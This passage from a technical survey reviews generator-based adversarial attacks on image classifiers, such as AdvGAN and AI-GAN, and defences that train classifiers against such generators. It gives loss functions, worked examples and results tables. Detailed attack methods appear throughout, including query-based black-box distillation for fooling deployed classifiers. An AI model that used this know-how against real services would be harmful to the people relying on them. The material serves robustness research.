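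The realism term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the standard GAN objective, with the attacked image $x + G(x)$ in place of the generated image $G(z)$. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced its logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

The hinge term limits the size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\max(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c)]$$

Here $\|G(x)\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The penalty is zero if this norm is below $c$, and otherwise equals the amount by which the norm exceeds $c$.

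A generator that always outputs $G(x) = 0$ would satisfy both the realism and hinge terms. The attacked image would be identical to the original, so the discriminator could only guess, and the perturbation would have zero size. Only the attack term favors a nonzero perturbation. Raising $\alpha$ therefore makes the perturbation harder to tell from natural image content but reduces the attack term's relative influence. Raising $\beta$ holds the perturbation's size closer to the allowance $c$, while raising $c$ allows a larger perturbation.

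The hinge term doesn't enforce the $\ell_\infty$ limits used in the tests, which were 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Changing one pixel of an MNIST image by 1 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of only 1 but exceeds the 0.3 limit, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within the limit but gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 8.4. Guaranteeing an $\ell_\infty$ limit therefore also requires clipping the generator's output.

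AdvGAN made undefended classifiers predict the attacker's chosen wrong class 97.1% to 98.3% of the time on three MNIST networks. In the published version of the paper, the rates on CIFAR-10 were 94.7% for a ResNet and 99.3% for a Wide ResNet, two common image classifiers. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the classifier's gradients to train the generator but not to use it afterwards.

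### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer had already trained attack networks without a discriminator. Their Adversarial Transformation Network $g$ minimises, over the training images,

$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(x), x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\ r(f(x), t)\big)$$

where $L_2$ measures the distance between its two arguments. The first part keeps the altered image close to the original. The second compares the classifier's output on the altered image with a desired output, which the reranking function $r$ constructs from the original output. It sets the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability, leaves the others alone, and rescales everything to add up to 1.

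Suppose the classifier gives an image of a 3 probabilities of 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the target is 7. The function raises the value for "7" to 1.05, and rescaling gives 0.54 for "7", 0.36 for "3" and 0.10 for "8". The target now ranks first, and the other classes keep their order. Baluja and Fischer wanted to preserve this order because doing so should require less change to the image than driving every other class to zero. The method also needs no true labels, because it builds the desired output from the classifier's predictions.

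The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between similarity to the original image and attack success. On MNIST, lowering it from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. The attack had no fixed perturbation budget, so these rates aren't directly comparable with AdvGAN's.

On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer compared networks that redraw the whole image with networks that only output a perturbation, using four target classes. The redrawing networks succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of images, depending on the design and target. The perturbation networks reached 85.6% for "zebra" but at most 0.2% for "volcano", even though "volcano" was the class used to choose the training settings. Although the perturbation networks received each image separately, they mostly ignored it and added nearly the same pattern every time.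 When the target was a soccer ball, one network added a patch that resembled part of a ball.

### What the discriminator adds

Baluja and Fischer suggested adding a discriminator in future work to make the altered images more realistic. Xiao and colleagues tested how the discriminator affects attack success by changing AdvGAN's loss on MNIST while keeping the perturbation budget at 0.3.

| Loss | Attack success rate |
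|---|---|
| Attack term and a plain norm penalty | 86.2% |
| Attack term and hinge term | 91.1% |
| Attack, hinge and realism terms | 98.3% |

The first two rows differ because a plain norm penalty discourages every change, even one well within the budget, while the hinge doesn't penalize small ones. The plain version resembles Baluja and Fischer's loss but lacks the reranking function, so the experiment doesn't test their complete method.

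The further gain from the discriminator is more surprising, because the generator has to balance realism against the attack. If training had found the best possible generator both with and without the realism term, using the same $\beta$ and $c$, adding the term could have lowered the attack loss only by letting the perturbations exceed the allowance $c$ by more. Otherwise, the gain must come from easier training or different settings. Xiao and colleagues give one figure for each loss and do not separate these explanations.

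They also asked people whether the attacked images looked realistic. The images came from an ImageNet-compatible set, and each perturbation targeted a random wrong class with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. All 100 attacks succeeded. Fifty online workers saw pairs of an original and its attacked version for two seconds and chose the more realistic image. In 500 choices, the workers picked the attacked image 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

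That result shows that the perturbations were hard to notice, but it is weak evidence that the discriminator made them so. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale, a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Other attacks might also go unnoticed at that size, and the study did not include any for comparison.

### Speed after training, and the cost of training

Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation attack took more than three hours. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) added PGD to the comparison, which took 0.7 seconds.

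None of these times includes training the generator. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports about 35 seconds for each pass over MNIST with a modified AdvGAN, so 100 passes would take 3,500 seconds, or nearly an hour. At 0.7 seconds per 1,000 images, PGD could produce five million examples in that time, or 83 for every image in the MNIST training set. The comparison is rough because the two timings may come from different hardware, but it suggests that a generator aimed at one fixed classifier saves time only if the attacker needs millions of examples or must respond instantly.

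### Attacking a classifier through its outputs

AdvGAN's training needs the target's gradients, so a black-box attacker must work through a substitute model. Xiao and colleagues train the substitute $f$ by distillation, which means matching the output probabilities of the black-box classifier $b$ and not only its labels:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(f(x), b(x))\big]$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The generator then trains against the substitute. The distillation images did not overlap with the target's training data.

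In static distillation, the attacker trains the substitute once, on ordinary images. The substitute may then match the target well on photographs but poorly on the perturbed images that matter for the attack. Dynamic distillation corrects this by alternating two steps:

1. Hold the substitute fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Submit the newly generated images to the target, and train the substitute to match the answers on both those images and the ordinary ones.

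The table gives the success rates, with the rates for an attacker who has the target's gradients alongside.

| Target | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation | Target's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

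On MNIST, the substitute had the same architecture as model C, which may explain why static distillation worked best against that model. On CIFAR-10, static distillation almost failed. Dynamic distillation restored most of the attack's success rate, but it requires repeated access to the target during training. A service could make the attack harder by limiting queries or returning only labels.

In the dynamic attack, the generator receives all its gradients from the substitute, so the attack works only to the extent that the substitute matches the target on generated images. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as not depending on transferability.

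### Success against adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training greatly reduced AdvGAN's success. Xiao and colleagues tested classifiers trained on FGSM examples, on FGSM examples from several networks, and on examples from an iterative attack, following Mądry and colleagues. The attacker did not know about the defence. The generator trained against an undefended classifier, and its images then went to a defended classifier with the same architecture. These are the success rates against iterative adversarial training:

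| Classifier | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate in every row except model B, where FGSM did better. But the comparison omits PGD. When Bai and colleagues included PGD in a similar test, it beat AdvGAN on three of four iteratively trained classifiers, including model A, where it succeeded 11.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for AdvGAN.

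The CIFAR-10 success rates may also include mistakes that the attacks didn't cause, since the network that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images. If the rates in the table count every wrong answer, they greatly overstate the effect of the attacks on the Wide ResNet.

Even without these problems, the test could not show how robust the defended classifiers were, because it measures only whether perturbations made for an undefended network also work on a defended one. A stronger attacker would train the generator against the defended network itself.

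### The MNIST challenge

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues set up such a test as a public contest. They released one adversarially trained network, kept the weights of a second one secret, and invited attacks with a budget of 0.3. The *mnist challenge* (2017) ranks attacks by the classifier's remaining accuracy, so a lower number is better for the attacker. AdvGAN left the secret network with 92.76% accuracy, an error rate of only 7.24% on the test images. With white-box access to the public network, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%, an error rate of 11.07%.

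AdvGAN finished first in the black-box table, which closed to submissions in October 2017. The next entry applied PGD to three independently trained copies of the defended network and reduced that network's accuracy to 93.54%. AdvGAN's lead was less than one percentage point.

The organisers then published the secret weights and opened a white-box table. Its best entry is Guided Local Attack, which reduced accuracy to 88.00% in August 2021. The organisers stopped taking submissions in May 2022, so the table does not reflect later attacks. AdvGAN's 88.93% does not appear there because it came from the public network.

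The white-box table also shows that the strength of the PGD baseline matters. A 100-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 92.52%, and adding 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62%. On the public network, Xiao and colleagues compared 88.93% accuracy under AdvGAN with 93.66% under PGD. The two networks differ, but most of AdvGAN's apparent advantage could disappear against PGD with restarts.

### One generator for every target class

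AdvGAN fixes the target class before training, so an attacker who wants to choose freely among ten classes needs ten generators. A single generator could cover all ten if it took the target class as a second input, but Bai and colleagues found this version of AdvGAN difficult to train. The generator must learn a different kind of perturbation for each target, and the attack loss provides little guidance at the start of training.

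AI-GAN first trains the generator to imitate PGD, a working attack. For the first ten passes over the data, the discriminator compares the generator's images with PGD's images for the same targets. After that, it compares them with real images, as in AdvGAN, which makes the perturbations less visible.

On MNIST, AI-GAN reached a 90% success rate in fewer passes than the modified AdvGAN. But each of its first ten passes took about 300 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for an AdvGAN pass, because PGD ran for 40 steps on every image. Those ten passes alone took as long as about 86 AdvGAN passes. AI-GAN's success rate was higher, however, averaging 99.4% and 99.7% over all targets on the two MNIST classifiers.

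The evidence that AdvGAN is hard to train for many target classes is limited. It comes from a paper that proposes a competing method and tests one simple modification of AdvGAN on two MNIST classifiers. Better tuning or another way of supplying the target class might have helped.

In the 2021 version of AI-GAN, the discriminator also classifies the images and trains on PGD examples. The generator must fool both this robust classifier and the target classifier, which pushes it towards stronger perturbations. Bai and colleagues also pre-trained the generator's encoder on unlabelled data.

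This version worked on datasets with more classes. Its average success rate was 90.5% and 87.8% on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, and 92.9% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. All these classifiers were undefended.

The 2021 comparison of AI-GAN with AdvGAN on CIFAR-10 appears to swap AdvGAN's two success rates. Bai and colleagues list 99.3% on the ResNet and 94.7% on the Wide ResNet, but Xiao and colleagues published the reverse. With the figures corrected, AI-GAN is slightly better on the ResNet, at 95.4% against 94.7%, and worse on the Wide ResNet, at 95.8% against 99.3%. One AI-GAN generator can thus replace ten AdvGAN generators with similar success, but it isn't clearly a stronger attack.

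### Transfer to classifiers the generator has not seen

A generator trained against one classifier can depend heavily on that classifier's particular weights. Baluja and Fischer trained networks that fooled their target MNIST classifier 82.5% of the time, but the same images fooled four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. One of the four differed from the target only in its random starting weights, and the images fooled it 15.7% of the time.

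During adversarial training, the classifier's weights change at every step, so a generator trained only once could soon be attacking an outdated version of the classifier. This is one reason to train the two networks at the same time.

Training a generator against several classifiers makes its perturbations more likely to fool classifiers it was not trained against. When Baluja and Fischer used three networks as targets, success on two other networks rose from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. Both rates were still below those for the three target networks, which ranged from 82.7% to 93.6%.

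Transfer has since become a separate line of research. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred attacks that use a substitute classifier to fool a target classifier without querying the target. It sorts them into six families, one of which uses trained generators. The others change how the attacker computes gradients, transforms the image, defines the loss, adapts the substitute or combines several substitutes.

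The review also provides a common test, using 1,000 ImageNet-type images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Any wrong answer counts as a success, an easier goal than the specific mistakes AdvGAN aimed for. An iterative version of FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 used to make the adversarial images 99.6% of the time, but fooled seven other undefended networks only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. Poor transfer is therefore a problem for gradient attacks as well as generators.

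Newer gradient attacks have narrowed the gap. One, GRA, succeeded on 46.3% to 84.6% of images against the same seven networks. To show good transfer, a generator should beat attacks like GRA, not only basic PGD. Wang and colleagues found that some published methods failed to outperform established baselines when tested under the same settings, so earlier comparisons may have been unfair.

*NAT* (2025) trains each generator to disrupt one neuron in a chosen layer of the source classifier, rather than the classifier's final output, to make the attacks transfer better to other classifiers. The evaluation covers 41 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids, as well as classifiers for birds, aircraft and cars.

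For the bird, aircraft and car classifiers, the attack uses 40 generators, ordered by how well they worked on a held-out classifier. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those of a single generator that produces one perturbation per image. It also requires 40 training runs, and attacking each image takes up to 40 forward passes, which reduces the speed advantage over PGD.

AdvGAN++, a later variant of AdvGAN, trains a generator that starts from latent features instead of the image itself. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) argues that the structure of a generative model favours changes that affect many classifiers, so it searches the latent space of an existing model instead of training an attack generator. However, the attacker must run a new search for each image.

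## Replacing the gradient attack with a generator that sees only the image

In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) replaced PGD in adversarial training with a generator that turns each image into a perturbation. They trained the generator and the classifier together, both from random starting weights, so that the generator could adapt as the classifier changed.

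Image-only generators have not become a standard replacement for gradient attacks in adversarial training, partly because a generator shared across all images is limited in the perturbations it can produce, and partly because it can adapt only so quickly as the classifier changes. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still lists FGSM and PGD as the usual ways to approximate the inner maximisation.

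### One objective for both networks

The classifier has weights $\theta$ and the generator $G$ has weights $\phi$. Wang and Yu train them on a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta,\ x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i),\ y_i\big)$$

The first sum is the loss on unaltered images, and the second is the loss on attacked ones. The weight $\lambda$, which Wang and Yu set to 1, balances the two. Only the second sum depends on the generator, which is trained to raise it, while the classifier is trained to lower both sums. The classifier takes the discriminator's place in the GAN game. Unlike AdvGAN, which has a discriminator to judge realism, this method uses no third network.

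The generator's last layer enforces the perturbation budget. It applies tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Multiplying the result by $\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel change smaller than $\varepsilon$, whatever the generator's weights are. AdvGAN's hinge term, by contrast, only discourages large perturbations. The perturbation could still push a nearly white pixel out of the valid range, so the attacked image may need clipping.

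The tanh layer's output approaches the limits but never reaches them, and its slope shrinks toward zero as it gets close. At an output of 0.99 the slope is about 0.02, so very little gradient reaches the generator's earlier layers. *GENADA* (2026), an attack generator for time series, uses tanh during training and replaces it with the sign function afterwards, which makes every change as large as the budget allows.

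### The amortisation gap

A generator can never do better than the best separate attack on each image. For any weights $\phi$, the perturbation $\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)$ is one of the changes that the budget allows. Its loss is therefore at most the highest loss that any allowed change to $x_i$ can cause. Averaging over the images preserves the inequality. The right-hand side below does not contain $\phi$, so the inequality also holds for the best possible generator weights:

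$$\max_{\phi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta, x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i), y_i\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The difference between the two sides is the amortisation gap. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the separate maxima on the right are equivalent to one joint maximum over all the images' perturbations. Training a generator searches only the combinations of perturbations that a single set of weights can produce.

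A small example shows how large the gap can be. A classifier with one input $x$ and a weight of 1 has the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yx})$. The data are two points, $x = 1$ with label $y = 1$ and $x = -1$ with label $y = -1$, and the perturbation budget is 0.5.

- With no attack, each point has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.313.
- Separate attacks move each point towards zero, to +0.5 and −0.5. Each then has a loss of 0.474.
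- A generator that can only output one constant must shift both points the same way. A shift of +0.5 moves −1 to −0.5 and raises its loss to 0.474, but it moves +1 to 1.5 and lowers that point's loss to 0.201. The mean is 0.338. A shift of −0.5 gives the same mean, and smaller shifts do worse.

The amortisation gap is 0.474 − 0.338, or 0.136. The constant generator achieves only 15% of the increase in loss that separate attacks achieve.

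A generator whose output depends on the input can recover almost all of this. For example, $G(x) = -\tanh(3x)$ moves the two points in opposite directions by nearly the full budget, giving a mean loss of 0.473. More generally, for a fixed classifier the best perturbation depends only on the image and its label, so a flexible enough network could learn it for every training image.

Wang and Yu tested how a generator's flexibility affects its attacks on a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 91.6% on unaltered images. A generator with 8 filters in its first layer cut that to 31.1%, one with 64 filters cut it to 6.1%, and PGD cut it to 1.3%. A generator that received only the label could produce just ten different patterns, but these were enough to cut accuracy to 11.2%.

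PGD also falls short of the true maximum, so the inequality does not show whether a generator or PGD is the stronger attack. A good generator can beat a weak PGD attack, as some of AdvGAN's results suggest.

### Why the generator falls behind

The function $-\tanh(3x)$ works because the classifier's weight is positive. If training made that weight negative, the same function would push both points the wrong way. The generator receives no information about the classifier's current weights, so it can adapt only through updates to its own weights.

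A two-feature example shows how this delay weakens the attack. Suppose the classifier's weights are (1, −0.4), the input is (1, 0) with label +1, and the budget is again 0.5. The strongest attack shifts the input by (−0.5, +0.5), and the generator has learned to produce that shift. The classifier then updates its weights to (1, 0.4). The strongest attack is now (−0.5, −0.5), which gives a loss of 0.554. The generator's old shift gives only 0.403, compared with 0.313 for no attack. FGSM would produce the new shift immediately, because it computes the gradient from the current weights.

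Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, measured an extreme form of this delay on MNIST, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and a budget of 0.1. They computed FGSM examples against one classifier and retrained it on a mixture of those examples and ordinary images. The retrained classifier's error rate was 1.0% on the old examples but 43.5% on new FGSM examples computed against it, almost as high as the 44.6% before retraining. After 80 rounds of attack and retraining, the error rate on new examples was still 11.7%. A generator that trains alongside the classifier should lag much less, but the same problem can arise.

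Wang and Yu think the generator's lack of access to $\theta$ suits their purpose. They argue that it puts the generator in a position similar to a black-box attacker's.

### Danskin's theorem and the classifier's update

The shortfall also affects how the classifier learns. In adversarial training, each update to the classifier treats the perturbations as constant, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem gives the conditions under which this shortcut is correct.

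Let $S$ be the set of allowed perturbations and write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. The worst-case loss is $v(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$. The theorem requires $S$ to be compact, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget satisfies, and the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ to exist and be continuous. If the weights then move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

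$$v'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*\in S^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that achieves the maximum. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, the formula simplifies to

$$\nabla v(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

So we can train the classifier with the ordinary gradient at the maximiser $\delta^*$, without accounting for how $\delta^*$ changes with the classifier's weights. A gradient step computed at any other perturbation lowers the loss on that perturbation but may not lower the worst-case loss.

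In the two-feature example, the weights are now (1, 0.4), and the classifier takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1.

- Training on the strongest attack changes the weights to about (1.21, 0.19). The worst-case loss falls from 0.554 to 0.469.
- Training on the generator's outdated attack changes them to about (1.17, 0.57). The loss on that attack falls from 0.403 to 0.351, but the worst-case loss stays at 0.554. The increase in the second weight gives the attacker as much as the increase in the first takes away.

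Even a generator that keeps up with the classifier has this problem if the amortisation gap is large. The classifier then minimises the left-hand side of the earlier inequality, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and can fall while that loss stays high. Mądry and colleagues reported a similar failure of FGSM training. Their smaller CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, correctly classified 90.9% of FGSM-attacked test images but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones.

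PGD does not meet the theorem's conditions either, but training with it works well in practice, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. Even with an exact maximiser, a step against the gradient may not lower the worst-case loss when several perturbations tie for the maximum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this, contradicting a corollary by Mądry and colleagues that such a step lowers the loss at any maximiser where the gradient is not zero.

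Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives a counterexample with a single weight $w$. Let the worst-case loss be the maximum of $w\delta$ over $\delta$ between −1 and 1, which equals $|w|$. At $w=0$, every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes $w$ negative and raises $|w|$. The original proof showed that the loss rises along the gradient, but its conclusion that the loss must fall in the opposite direction doesn't follow, because the loss can rise both ways at a kink like this one.

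Latorre and colleagues proposed combining several maximisers to find a direction that does lower the loss. Their method raised robustness faster early in training for some networks on CIFAR-10, but ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, both of which are very common. Cevher, a co-author of that paper, concludes that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice. The theorem explains why a larger shortfall makes the classifier's updates less reliable, but it cannot prove that PGD training works or that generator training fails. Experiments are needed to measure how much the shortfall matters.

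### White-box results

Wang and Yu compared ordinary training, PGD training and training with their generator. The PGD used for both training and testing took ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly when the attacker has the classifier's weights.

| Dataset and classifier | Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
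| MNIST, small network | Ordinary | 99.4% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| | PGD | 98.7% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| | Generator | 99.3% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Ordinary | 91.6% | 57.3% | 1.3% |
| | PGD | 75.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| | Generator | 91.1% | 72.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 94.7% | 62.4% | 1.1% |
| | PGD | 83.5% | 67.9% | 60.2% |
| | Generator | 91.3% | 73.8% | 49.6% |

Generator training made classifiers far more robust than ordinary training did and only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Under PGD attacks, however, its accuracy trailed that of PGD training by nearly six points on MNIST and by more than ten on the Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, it scored 30.3%, compared with 38.4% for PGD training.

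The smaller CIFAR-10 ResNet is the exception. Wang and Yu write that PGD training did best on this network under PGD attack, but in their own results generator training is three points ahead. The PGD-trained network was unusually poor, with only 75.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Wang and Yu attribute this to the network's limited capacity, and the wider network supports that explanation, because PGD training was again clearly ahead on it.

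The generator-trained classifiers also lost much more accuracy than the PGD-trained ones when the attack changed from FGSM to PGD. On the Wide ResNet, the losses were 24 and 8 points respectively. We would expect this from an amortisation gap. Training with the generator makes the classifier resist simple perturbations, but the generator misses many that a separate search can find.

The CIFAR-10 figures may not be comparable with those of other papers. Wang and Yu rescaled the pixels to between −1 and 1 and set the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ to 8/256, but did not state which scale $\varepsilon$ refers to. If it refers to the new scale, the budget is half the usual one. That could explain why their undefended networks kept 57.3% and 62.4% accuracy under FGSM, while those of Mądry and colleagues kept 27.5% and 32.7%. The three training methods can still be compared with each other because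 all three faced the same attacks.

Another test shows that, during joint training, the generator also did not learn the strongest attacks it could produce. Wang and Yu fixed the weights of the finished CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a new 64-filter generator against it. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 53.7%. The same kind of generator cut the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.3% to 71.3%. The jointly trained classifier had already faced a generator of this design, so the new generator's success cannot come from greater flexibility.

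A defender who tests a classifier only against the generator used in training would miss this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which studies the internal structure of language models, guards against the same error. Its training method reuses one set of adversarial values across batches to save computation, but its evaluation starts a new attack for each batch and runs it for more steps.

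More flexible generators did not make the classifier more robust during joint training. Classifiers trained with the 8-filter and 64-filter generators scored 33.6% and 33.4% under PGD, while one trained with the label-only generator scored 37.7%. The 64-filter design had reached 44.3% in the main experiment, so the training settings mattered more than the choice of generator.

The method also did not clearly save computation. To keep the generator strong enough, Wang and Yu trained it for five gradient steps per classifier update on CIFAR-10 and 25 on MNIST. Each step runs through both the generator and the classifier, whereas the PGD baseline takes ten steps through the classifier alone.

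### Black-box results

Wang and Yu's claim to match PGD training concerns black-box attacks. To test these, they trained a second copy of each classifier from different random weights, attacked the copy, and gave the resulting images to the original. The next table shows accuracy on PGD images made with each kind of copy.

| Dataset and classifier | Training | Attack from ordinary copy | Attack from PGD-trained copy | Attack from generator-trained copy |
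|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | PGD | 96.2% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| | Generator | 96.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 74.2% | 55.7% | 73.1% |
| | Generator | 79.5% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD | 83.0% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| | Generator | 81.7% | 76.0% | 62.7% |

On MNIST, the two methods perform almost equally. On CIFAR-10, each classifier is weakest against images from a copy trained the same way. If the attacker can choose the best of the three copies, generator training does better than the other method on the ResNet (66.7% vs. 55.7%) but worse on the Wide ResNet (62.7% vs. 68.8%).

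Much of generator training's advantage on the ResNet comes from the classifier's higher accuracy before any attack. Images from the ordinary copy lower the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by only about 1 point, from 75.3% to 74.2%, but lower the generator-trained classifier's by nearly 12. The generator-trained classifier is less robust in the sense that attacks change more of its answers, but a user who cares about the total number of correct answers might still prefer it.

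Training on a fixed set of attacks can work as well against black-box attacks. Wang and Yu also tried ensemble adversarial training, which adds images made in advance against other networks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it scored 85.2% against PGD images from the ordinary copy, nearly six points above generator training. Against those from the PGD-trained copy, it scored 67.4%, nearly seven points below. Under white-box PGD, it scored 11.4%. Wang and Yu draw no conclusion about which method is better against black-box attacks, but training with a generator that changes during training was clearly better in their white-box tests.

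### Hamm's minimax attack network

Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier against a simpler generator, with three fully connected layers of 300 units. It receives the correct label as well as the image, which makes its task easier. Their main change is to the classifier's loss. If $f(\theta,\phi)$ is the mean loss on attacked images, the classifier minimises

$$f(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|\nabla_\phi f(\theta,\phi)\right\|^2$$

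The second term is large when a small change to the generator's weights would raise the loss sharply. The penalty therefore favours classifier weights for which the generator's next update would raise the loss only slightly. Ordinary alternating training, as in a GAN, trains the classifier only against the generator's current attack.

On MNIST, the penalty mattered most at the largest budget, 0.4 on pixels running from −1 to 1. When Hamm and Mehra trained a new attack network against each finished classifier, the error rate was 36.4% with the penalty and 89.7% with ordinary alternation. The classifier trained with the penalty also had an error rate of 7.9% under FGSM, an attack it had never trained on. Classifiers trained on gradient attacks did not show the same resistance to attack networks. After 80 rounds of FGSM training, one classifier got 13.1% of images wrong under FGSM at a budget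 of 0.2, but all of them wrong under an attack network.

Those results suggest that a generator can find attacks that a single gradient step misses. On CIFAR-10, however, the generator was weaker than FGSM, which takes one gradient step. At a budget of 0.05, the generator raised an undefended classifier's error rate from 22.2% to 50.4%, while FGSM raised it to 76.6%. A classifier trained against the generator had an error rate of 23.9% under a newly trained generator, nearly as low as with no attack. Under FGSM, its error rate was 73.1%, hardly better than with no defence.

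Hamm and Mehra's defence worked against its own class of attacks but gave almost no protection against others. This is a clearer failure than any in Wang and Yu's experiments, perhaps because the attack network was so small. Hamm and Mehra's MNIST figures may also make the method look better than it is, because the comparison includes FGSM but not PGD.

### A critic for the classifier's mistakes

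Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, kept a gradient attack and added a GAN's discriminator. Their "generator" is a fixed procedure that changes an image until the classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class with high confidence. The discriminator, which they call a critic, is trained to distinguish these images from real members of that class. The classifier trains on ordinary images, with an additional loss term that rewards it when the adversarial examples made against it fool the critic.

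The aim is a classifier that changes its label from 7 to 1 only if the top stroke is removed. An attack would then produce an image that a person would also call a 1. The method drops the assumption that every perturbation keeps the original label, so it needs no fixed limit on perturbation size.

For each attack, Matyasko and Chau measured how large the perturbation had to be, relative to the image, to change the classifier's answer. For a strong optimisation attack on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, this ratio was 0.148 for the undefended classifier, 0.191 after FGSM training and 0.278 with the critic. The critic raised the error rate on unaltered images from 0.64% to 0.93%, whereas FGSM training lowered it to 0.55%.

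Online workers also labelled the adversarial images. They chose the attacker's target class for 2.5% of the images made against the undefended classifier, 19.1% after FGSM training and 92.3% with the critic. Another defence, which directly enlarges the distance between training images and the classifier's decision boundary, reached 81.8% without a critic, so a large part of the effect does not depend on the GAN.

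The experiments cover only MNIST and do not compare the critic with PGD training. The method requires more computation than ordinary adversarial training, because each classifier update must differentiate through every step of the attack.

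## Generators that use the classifier's gradient or output a distribution

A generator whose only input is the image lags behind a changing classifier. Giving it the gradient of the classifier's loss as another input removes much of this delay. In the earlier two-feature example, the generator kept producing the outdated shift (−0.5, +0.5) after the classifier's weights had changed to (1, 0.4). At those weights, the loss gradient for the input (1, 0) is about (−0.27, −0.11). A generator that has learned to output the budget times the sign of the gradient produces the strongest shift, (−0.5, −0.5), without any change to its own weights.

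A network that receives the classifier's gradient can imitate FGSM with one fixed set of weights. Training such a network is therefore worthwhile only if it produces stronger attacks than FGSM or matches PGD with less computation.

### The Generative Adversarial Trainer

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, gave the generator $G$ only a gradient, without the image. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who generated inputs at the edge of the training distribution.) If $F_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the generator's input is $\Delta = \nabla_x F_y(x)$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log F_y$, so its gradient is $-\Delta/F_y$, which points in exactly the opposite direction. The generator minimises

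$$F_y\big(x+G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

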